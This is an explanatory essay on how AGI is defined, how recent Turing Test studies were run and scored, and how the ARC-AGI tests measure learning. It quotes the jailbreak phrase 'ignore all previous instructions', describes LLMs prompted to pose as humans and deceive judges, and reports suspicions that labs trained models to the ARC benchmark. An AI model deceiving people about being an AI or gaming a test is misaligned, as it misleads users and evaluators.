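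The definition also shifts a little over physical tasks. Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, noticed that the four academics begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics say that some of those tasks involve moving and handling things, the academics reply that this demand is biased towards humans. Story found that puzzling, since their own definition uses humans as the measure. They could fix this by excluding physical tasks from the start, as Morris and colleagues do.

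### An average adult, the best expert, or all the experts together

All of these definitions except the formula compare machines with people, and the result depends heavily on which people are used. In a made-up example, three people take three tests, each scored out of 100.

| | Diagnosing an illness | Drafting a contract | Proving a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina, a doctor | 95 | 30 | 20 |
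| Ben, a lawyer | 25 | 90 | 15 |
| Chloe, a mathematician | 20 | 35 | 95 |
| *Middle score* | *25* | *35* | *20* |
| *Best score* | *95* | *90* | *95* |

If general intelligence means matching the best expert in each field, none of the three people in the table has it. Each matches the best score on one test and falls far short on the other two. Adding more people wouldn't change this result, since nobody is the world's best doctor, lawyer and mathematician at once.

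The middle score is an easier standard, and all three people reach it on two of the three tests. They pass if the rule is "most tasks" but fail if it is "every task", because Amina scores below it on contracts, Ben on theorems and Chloe on diagnosis. Legg's proposed test, in which one failure disqualifies a machine, is therefore fair only if it is limited to tasks that practically everyone can do.

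A machine that scored 60 on every test would beat the middle score on all three, which no person in the table does, but it wouldn't reach the best score on any. Someone could reasonably call it more general than Amina, Ben or Chloe if the standard is the middle score, but would say it had failed completely if the standard is the best score.

The Levels of AGI scale is stricter here than the word "Competent" suggests. It would compare a system's diagnoses with those of people who can diagnose, and its contracts with those of people who can draft them. If the median doctor scored 85 on the diagnosis test and the median lawyer scored 80 on the contract test, Amina, Ben and Chloe would each reach the bar only in their own profession. If the task list includes many professions, no individual human meets the standard for Competent AGI.

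The highest standard is a composite of all experts. It covers what the best people can do separately and what they can do only by combining their knowledge. A medical negligence case, for example, requires both Amina and Ben. Legg's "full AGI" uses this standard. So does the definition that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, attributes to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which describes a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". One definition collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* goes further and requires a machine to do better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

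Other proposals fall in between. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by ten abilities, with a well-educated adult as the standard. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". According to 吴's summary, he means a system that matches or exceeds top experts in most important fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

There is a decent argument for the higher standards. Amina scored 30 on contracts more because she didn't go to law school than because of any limit on her ability, so the best scores in the table may be a better guide than her own to what human intelligence can reach. But this argument is about learning, and a definition based on learning can make the point more directly. Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, describes AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". François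 Chollet's definition adds that it must learn efficiently.

Legg and Hutter raised the same issue by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns fast but can do little, so the answer depends on whether intelligence means present ability or the capacity to gain more.

An individual human seems the right standard for judging whether a machine has the kind of general intelligence that people have, because any higher standard implies that people lack it too. Expert and composite standards suit the separate question of when AI could take over the most difficult work. Chen, the Nature piece's lead author, complains that people in the debate often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and the composite standard does come close to superintelligence.

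### When a contract depended on the word

For several years a definition of AGI also had legal force. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts that under the agreement Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, even though it stood to benefit from Microsoft losing those rights.

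The charter's definition was too loose for this purpose, and the two companies later added a dollar figure. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarizes a report by The Information, a technology news site. According to the report, their contract defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and can generate the maximum returns due to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

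The condition made sense as a safeguard for Microsoft, since it kept OpenAI from ending the deal early just by announcing AGI, but it has little to do with intelligence. A highly intelligent system that OpenAI gave away might never earn $100 billion, and a very profitable one could be fairly narrow. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was making a forecast about a commercial target as much as about machines when he said that he did not expect AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" any time soon, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*.

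The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025. In the announcement, OpenAI (2025) said that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Less depended on the outcome than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came first. But three things still hung on it:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including Azure's position as the only cloud service through which developers could reach OpenAI's models, lasted until AGI.
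- Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- The two companies' revenue-sharing agreement would also end with the panel's verdict.

On 27 February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but on 27 April they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies can now be licensed too. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

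The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. This reading is well supported, because nothing in the announced terms depends on a declaration of AGI. The announced payments and licences did not change when Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era that September.

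### Is the concept empty?

Some people in the industry now want to drop the term AGI. Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has called it outdated. OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles puts less weight on AGI than its 2018 charter did, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Toner makes the best case for giving up the term. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI was so far from all of them that a vague term was good enough. People could also assume that machines would improve evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp to that of a human, and so meet all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI became very good at some things while remaining poor at others, and the best systems now meet some definitions but fall well short of others. One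 person may use "AGI" to mean a chatbot with tools, and another to mean an AI that could run civilization without people. Toner would rather name specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research or that no longer needs humans for its energy and chips.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to this sort of complaint in June 2026 that a vague destination looks sharp from afar and blurs as you get closer. The Alps, for example, have a clear outline from the plain, but there is no exact spot on the road up through the foothills where they begin. Travellers may argue about whether they have arrived without doubting that the Alps exist. Similarly, people had little reason to argue about borderline cases of AGI when there weren't any, so the current arguments are what we would expect if machines were getting close.

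I think Irving's image answers the charge of emptiness.

All the definitions exclude Deep Blue and the calculator, and many of their differences are about how much of the same ability to require, which the Levels of AGI scale handles well. But some definitions require different abilities. A system could do most paid work after enormous amounts of training and still learn unfamiliar skills slowly, so it would meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's. Progress toward one does not guarantee progress toward the other. Toner's practical advice to state a definition and a human standard therefore still holds despite the reply, because the word "AGI" is misleading without them.

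AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, written after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, argues that a company's declaration of AGI, on whatever definition, would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI was an exception at the time, but it no longer is.

吴 distinguishes between two kinds of announcement. "GPT-6 Astra is an AGI" is a technical claim, and whoever makes it should give the public a definition, a list of conditions and independent tests. Someone who says "Welcome to the AGI era" seems to be making a similar claim but commits to almost nothing. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, came closer to the first kind in 2024, when he said that if AGI meant passing nearly every exam designed for humans, it might arrive within five years. Passing exams is a poor definition of AGI for the reasons Mitchell gave, but anyone can check whether a machine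 has met it.

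## Running and reading a Turing Test

The British mathematician Alan Turing also wanted a question about machines whose answer people could check. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. Researchers still play versions of this game, and since 2025 some have reported that LLMs win it. Turing left many of the rules open, so how much these results mean depends on the rules the researchers chose.

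### Turing's game

In Turing's game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. Most testers now use a simpler form, the three-party Turing Test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine at once and has to pick the person.

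Typing hides the players' voices and faces but lets the judge ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. The sample reply to the sum comes after 30 seconds and is 105,621, but the right answer is 105,721. A person might be this slow and make this mistake, so a machine that gave the right answer at once would probably lose.

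Turing recognized that having to pass as human puts machines at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a computer would also do badly, since his arithmetic would give him away, and a machine might think quite differently from a person. He replied that this objection doesn't matter if a machine plays well anyway. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that, on his view, doing well is enough to show that a machine thinks, though one that does badly may still be thinking. For example, an LLM that truthfully says it is an AI loses immediately, whatever else it can do.

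In 1950 Turing also forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes of questioning. Many testers have since treated the 70% and the five minutes as the rules. In 2014 the organizers of a contest at the University of Reading announced on this basis that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. But in 1952 Turing said that no machine would pass for at least 100 years. Unless he had become much more pessimistic in two years, he can't have meant his earlier forecast as the pass mark.

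### The choices a tester makes

A tester first has to decide whether the judge talks to one party or two. In a two-party test, the judge has a single conversation and says whether the other party is human. In a two-party study from 2024, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and the researchers said that people could not distinguish it from a human. But *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judges took real people for humans 67% of the time, so GPT-4 scored above chance but below the real people. A three-party test avoids this confusion because the judge compares the machine directly with a person in every game and knows that exactly one of them is human.

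The tester also has to decide on a time limit, if any, and choose the judges. Turing's paper mentions five minutes only in its forecast. He said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines, and most studies have used students or paid volunteers.

The tester's instructions to the machine are very important. The tester must at least tell an LLM to pose as a human, and can also give it a character to play, including details such as its age and spelling.

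Finally, the tester needs a pass mark. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, and there are three common readings of what it has to be:

- **At least 30%.** This comes from the forecast, since a judge who is right at most 70% of the time is wrong at least 30% of the time.
- **Not reliably below 50%.** A judge who can't tell the two apart can only guess, and so picks the machine in about half of the games.
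- **As high as the man's win rate in the man-and-woman game.** This is closest to the question in Turing's paper, but it requires a second experiment.

### The study in which LLMs passed

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the largest of the recent three-party studies. Jones and Bergen, both cognitive scientists, released the paper as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

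Each volunteer played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes. A typical conversation had about eight messages, so the judge sent only about four. The software delayed the machine's replies in proportion to their length, so that speed wouldn't reveal which chat partner was the machine.

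The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules to imitate a psychotherapist. Jones and Bergen gave the LLMs one of two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing Test and should convince the judge that it was human, and they included useful background, such as recent news. In the "persona" prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona, as well as GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study.

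The table gives the win rates over all 1,023 games.

| System | Students | Prolific volunteers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Which models passed depends on the pass mark. If it is 30%, GPT-4.5 passed even with the plain prompt, and ELIZA came within three points of passing among the Prolific volunteers. I wouldn't trust a pass mark that a 1960s chatbot nearly reaches. If it is 50%, the two LLMs passed in both groups only when they had a persona.

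### From raw counts to a verdict

A win rate above 50% could be luck, so the next step is to ask how often guessing would produce it. Among the Prolific volunteers, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 111 of 147 games. If every judge had tossed a coin, the expected number of wins would be half of 147, or 73.5. The actual number would vary around that with a standard deviation of √(147 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 6.06. The z-score is the distance from the expected number, measured in standard deviations:

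$$z = \frac{111 - 73.5}{6.06} \approx 6.19$$

Researchers usually treat a z-score above about 2 as significant. If the judges had decided by coin toss, GPT-4.5 would have won at least 111 times in fewer than one in a billion experiments. (Jones and Bergen report a z-score of 5.87, which matches a calculation that uses odds instead of win rates and leads to the same conclusion.) The 95% confidence interval for the win rate is about 69% to 82%.

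LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games with the students, when guessing would give 54. The z-score is −0.96, so Jones and Bergen could not show that the students did better than chance, and they counted this as a pass. But given the margin of error, LLaMa's win rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so the students may have been guessing or may have had a modest ability to spot LLaMa.

A general weakness of the 50% rule is that a machine passes when the tester fails to find a difference, which is easy in a small or careless experiment. A machine that won only 4 games out of 10 would pass, because 10 games are too few to distinguish that result from coin tossing. Inattentive judges would also help a machine pass.

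Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether the judges were choosing at random. If they had been, ELIZA would have won about half its games. It won 23%, so the judges were paying attention and the experiment could detect a bad imitation. This doesn't show that it could also detect a slightly imperfect one.

GPT-4.5's win rate was well above 50% in both groups, so its result doesn't depend on failing to find a difference. But judges who could not tell GPT-4.5 from the person would have picked it as the human half of the time. They picked it much more often, so something in its messages must have set it apart from the person, and they mistook that for a sign of humanity. GPT-4.5 therefore failed the test on a strict reading of "indistinguishable".

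Jones and Bergen answer that people vary as well. If two humans competed, the judge might reliably prefer the chattier one, and nobody would conclude that the other was a machine. Judges compare each conversation with their own idea of how humans and AIs write, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. The human players also weren't told to act like a slangy 19-year-old, and they might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been. I find this convincing, but it means the win rate partly measures the judges' expectations, which can change as people get used to chatbots.

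### Fifteen minutes instead of five

An interrogator can learn little from four messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific volunteers and 396 games. Every game lasted the full 15 minutes, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so this experiment used GPT-5.

GPT-5 with the persona won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Both LLMs passed again. GPT-5's lead over the human players was only just significant (z-score about 2.3), and it was right at the conventional limit after Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses. There is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 did at least as well as a person, but only weak evidence that it did better.

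Comparing GPT-5's 59% with the 76% that GPT-4.5 scored among Prolific volunteers doesn't show whether longer games helped the judges, because both the model and the time limit changed. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison, since it had the persona and Prolific judges both times. Its score fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute games, but a drop of that size could easily be chance. The five-minute games gave a similar hint, as judges were more likely to identify LLaMa as the machine in longer conversations. Extra time may help a little, but 15 minutes was not enough for people to beat these models.

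### The study in which judges caught the machine

Temtsin and colleagues, most of them at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, got nearly the opposite result. They tested GPT-4-Turbo in 37 games with no time limit, and 36 of the 37 judges (97%) identified the machine.

The researchers tried to follow Turing's paper closely. The judge sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each conversation, and ended the game by putting a sticky note marked "HUMAN" or "COMPUTER" on each. Everyone practised first with a dummy chatbot whose questions included "What is your favorite rugby team?" The researchers kept students and staff from computer science and philosophy out of the machine games, since Turing had not wanted experts.

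The researchers also ran 37 games of the man-and-woman version. In these, 16 judges (43%) answered correctly, which is not significantly different from guessing. To pass, the machine would have had to fool judges about as often as they were fooled in these games, but it fooled only one judge.

The small sample can't explain the gap. One win in 37 games makes a true win rate above about 14% unlikely, and GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73% of its games in San Diego.

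The five-minute limit in earlier studies is probably not the main reason their results differ from those of Temtsin and colleagues, who blame it for much of the LLMs' apparent success. Temtsin and colleagues' games with the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five. But the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. In Jones and Bergen's longer games, which lasted almost exactly as long, judges still performed at chance.

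The difference in models is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the most similar model in the San Diego study, GPT-4o, won only 21% of its games with the plain prompt. Jones and Bergen's judges therefore identified it correctly about 79% of the time, even with just five minutes.

The prompt also affects the result. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at their university and make frequent grammatical errors, but also to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences" and seldom ask a question back. Few students chat like that. In San Diego, judges cited language style more often than any other reason for their choices, and GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when its prompt included the slangy persona. A prompt that asks for formal language could easily make a model lose many games.

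The setting may also have mattered, because the judge and the human player belonged to the same university and could ask each other about it. The San Diego students did better than the Prolific volunteers, and Jones and Bergen suggest that knowing the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus may have helped them.

I suspect the model and the prompt account for most of the gap, though we can't separate their effects using these two studies alone. A tester could do so by repeating the Canterbury games with the San Diego persona. The two results don't contradict each other, because GPT-4-Turbo could fail with a formal prompt while GPT-4.5 passes with a slangy persona.

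Temtsin and colleagues noticed that an earlier persona prompt, for a young person who made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously, resembled the character of Eugene Goostman. They suspected that clever prompting explained the pass. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions from someone, including ELIZA, and that developers could train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a fair defence of the result, but a weaker one if the aim is to measure what a model can work out for itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

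### What the judges asked about

Turing imagined judges who asked about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen classified what their judges actually did in the five-minute games, and a game could fall into several categories:

- 61% included small talk, such as questions about the other party's day or job.
- 50% included questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences.
- 19% included a direct question about whether the other party was human.
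- 13% tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the chat window.
- 12% tested knowledge or reasoning.

A model can't demonstrate much reasoning when a judge makes small talk, such as asking how its weekend was. So in most games the judge did not test the abilities Turing had in mind, let alone the wide range of tasks in most definitions of AGI.

The judges' explanations also support this. They cited typos, how smoothly the conversation went, and often a gut feeling. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who decided a player was human because the player didn't know something, so a model has to avoid showing broad knowledge to pass as human.

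The win rates are even stronger evidence that the test is not a good measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with one prompt and 73% with the other, though its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same under both. GPT-4o can write programs and explain chemistry, but it did no better than ELIZA, which can do neither.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness. In 1950 the most obvious difference between a machine and a person was the machine's lack of intelligence, so a machine that seemed human would also have seemed intelligent. Computers have since become so good at arithmetic and chess that skill at either no longer suggests a human, and judges look for personality instead.

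They don't accept that the models won by cheap tricks alone, because a model has to seem more human than about half of the real people it plays against. ELIZA's poor results support them up to a point. Holding a conversation that strangers find natural takes a good command of language and some grasp of what people expect, and no program could have done it in 2000. But a model can have both abilities and still be unable to plan or to learn a new skill. The 73% is therefore weak evidence of AGI, although people who say AGI has arrived have cited it.

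### Too easy, too hard

Critics have long complained that the Turing Test is too easy because people readily see a mind in simple programs. This is known as the ELIZA effect, after the chatbot whose users attributed human qualities to it. ELIZA's 23% is weaker evidence of this effect than it seems, since many of the judges who chose it did so because it didn't behave like an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These judges were reasoning sensibly from what they knew of ChatGPT, even though they reached the wrong answer. Philosophers raise a deeper objection, that a machine might give all the right answers without thinking at all. Their examples are the Chinese Room and the giant lookup table.

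Others object that the test is too hard, since the machine has to lie while the person only has to be honest. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models". The test also requires a specifically human kind of intelligence, as Turing partly acknowledged.

Both complaints can be right, since the first is about unintelligent machines that pass and the second is about intelligent machines that fail. A high or low win rate is therefore poor evidence of whether a machine is intelligent, unless the judges ask much harder questions.

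### Harder questions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", as Rapaport (2026) recounts in *Has AI Succeeded?*. In Rapaport's version, the friendly judge is an ordinary person who has a short chat and sees no reason for suspicion, while the probing judge is an AI expert who knows the mistakes such systems tend to make and looks for them.

Unrestricted questioning makes a Turing Test harder to pass because developers can prepare a program for small talk but not for everything. A judge might ask for a joke, then ask why it is funny, then ask how it would have to change if the characters were fish. Each follow-up depends on the last answer, so memorized replies soon run out. Restricting the questions makes preparation easier. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in 1991, at first limited each conversation to one topic,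 which the program's developer chose.

Jones and Bergen did not restrict topics, but most of their judges chose to be friendly. The few who typed nonsense or used "jailbreaks", such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate. These tactics may have helped, or good judges may just have been more likely to use them. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because the models' training data is full of people describing both.

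Knowing a lot about LLMs, or using chatbots often, did not make volunteers better judges. But the study didn't recruit experts, pay judges for being right, or let them practise with feedback. I expect at least one of these changes would lower the models' win rates, and until someone tries them, the results apply only to untrained people with little at stake.

Rapaport sensibly concludes that there is no single Turing Test. He would ask whether a system consistently passes many tests of this kind with many judges.

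### Has anyone followed Turing's rules?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science rejects every reported pass of the Turing Test on the grounds that none of the tests followed Turing's terms. Temtsin and colleagues make much the same criticism of earlier studies and describe their own as the closest yet to Turing's terms.

They are right that Jones and Bergen did not run the man-and-woman game, and that the main study took its five-minute limit from a forecast. But neither departure seems to matter much. Temtsin and colleagues found that judges of the man-and-woman game did no better than chance, and concluded that 50% is a reasonable substitute for the result of that game. For tests that use 50%, they recommend a limit of between 14 and 23 minutes, and Jones and Bergen's second set of games had a limit of 15.

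Turing gave too few rules for anyone to reproduce his test exactly. He didn't fix the number of games or their length, and in places he seems to have both the man and the machine pretend to be a woman. By the encyclopedia's interpretation, he also ruled out the trick questions that computer scientists use to unmask chatbots. If so, the jailbreaks that worked best in San Diego would be against the rules, and an expert's aggressive probing might be too. Making the test stricter may improve it, but won't necessarily bring it closer to Turing's.

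### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor avoided this problem by writing down their own rules in advance. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing Test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the terms. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of conversation in a single trial, and a full session has at least three trials. The computer has to meet two conditions:

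1. At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The first condition alone would be weak, because the computer would meet it half the time if all three judges tossed coins. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, and two hours allow far more probing than 15 minutes. A three-person committee, with one member from each side and one from the middle ground, chooses the judges, so Kapor's side can press for tough ones.

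Kurzweil did not claim victory after the Eugene Goostman announcement. He posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The San Diego results are much better than Goostman's, but they don't settle the bet either, because no game lasted longer than 15 minutes.

No winner has been publicly reported so far. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). He can call for a session before 2029, but under the rules he would have to find the money for it.

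## Testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar task: the ARC-AGI series

A judge in a Turing Test could make up a game and see how quickly the other party works out the rules without being told them. Hardly anyone does this, and it is awkward to do in a text chat. François Chollet, a French computer scientist who used to work at Google, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability to learn an unfamiliar task. He published the first of them in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, in which he argued that most tests of AI measured the wrong thing.

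### Buying skill

Chollet objected to treating skill as a measure of intelligence. Developers can get almost any level of skill at a fixed task if they write enough of the solution into the program or supply enough training data. Deep Blue's engineers wrote a lot of chess knowledge into the program, and AlphaZero got its skill from millions of games against itself. Someone who plays decent chess after fifty games would lose to either program, but has shown an ability to learn that neither program has.

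Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to become good at a task it has not met before. Without some of its subscripts, his formula is:

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

- **T** is a task, and the average covers every task in the range the tester cares about.
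- **θ** (theta) is the level of skill that the system has to reach, and **ω** (omega) is the value the tester places on that task.
- **C** is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice that leads to the required skill, and **p** is its probability.
- **GD** is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that the practice material does not give away.
- **P** stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system had before it started.
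- **E** is experience, the amount of relevant information the system receives while learning.

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.4 units of experience, its ratio is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. If the second needs 4.9 units because it needs the same information repeated, its ratio is 0.5 / (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1, a tenth of the first program's, even though both play equally well.

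Legg and Hutter's formula would not separate the two programs in this way, because it counts the reward an agent collects regardless of how much of the solution its developers built in. As with their formula, nobody can calculate Chollet's exactly, because he defined difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of the shortest possible programs. His test works around this by giving everyone the same few examples, relying on knowledge that everyone should already have, and measuring the skill that results.

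### Grid puzzles

The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. The solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old solutions should not help. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together.

The test remained unsolved for about five years. According to ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 913 teams entered the first public contest in 2020, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a neural network on a puzzle's own examples before the network answers. LLMs that answered without reasoning first did badly,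 and the newest of these still did in March 2026.

OpenAI's o3 ended this period in December 2024 by scoring 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* gives Chollet's cost estimates, which are about $30 per puzzle at the lower-compute setting and $3,000 at the higher one. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that reasoning models could do something that ordinary LLMs had failed to do even as they grew larger.

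The puzzles were harder for people than the test's reputation suggests. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles. A solver might have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The released version of o3 scored about 3% that April, compared with an average of 60% for people, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

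This version stayed difficult for the best commercial models for less than a year. By December 2025, the startup Poetiq had scored 75% on the public puzzles by adding its own software to GPT-5.2, at a cost of under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

The annual ARC Prize competition took longer, because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best 2025 entry scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize in December 2026 with a system that scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles.

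ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, doubts that the leading models' scores came purely from better reasoning. A lab can have a model invent new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful attempts. After millions of rounds, few of the hidden puzzles would be new to the model. As evidence, ARC Prize points to the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colour codes ARC uses.

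This shows that Gemini had seen a good deal of ARC material in training, but not how much of its score depended on that material. If ARC Prize is right, the labs used training data to make their models skilled at the test, which Chollet had warned about in 2019 and had designed the test to prevent.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. ARC Prize published 25 of them as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition.

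The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize's prompt to the models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and did not explain what winning meant.

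The solver of a grid puzzle sees all the evidence at the start, but the player of these games has to find out what each key does, how the objects behave and which outcome finishes the level. One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player learns what they do by running into them. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

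ARC Prize tried to rule out some shortcuts. It had software make up to a million random moves in each game to check that a player could not get past the opening level by luck. It also compared the games with each other and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

Developers can study the public games, so ARC Prize ignores scores on them. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying recorded human games, which takes no intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several research teams that have since reported 99% or 100% on the public set with agents that work out the rules, but ARC Prize has not verified those scores.

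### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, without selecting for puzzle-solving ability, and had them play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

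The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All 10 people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

A typical person who tried the whole set would therefore probably finish less than half of it. As with Amina, Ben and Chloe, the group sets a much higher standard than any one member would. The scoring rule raises the standard further. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect the human baseline.

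### Scoring one level

An action is anything that affects the game, such as pressing a key. Thinking and writing notes are free. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model used, its score for that level is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

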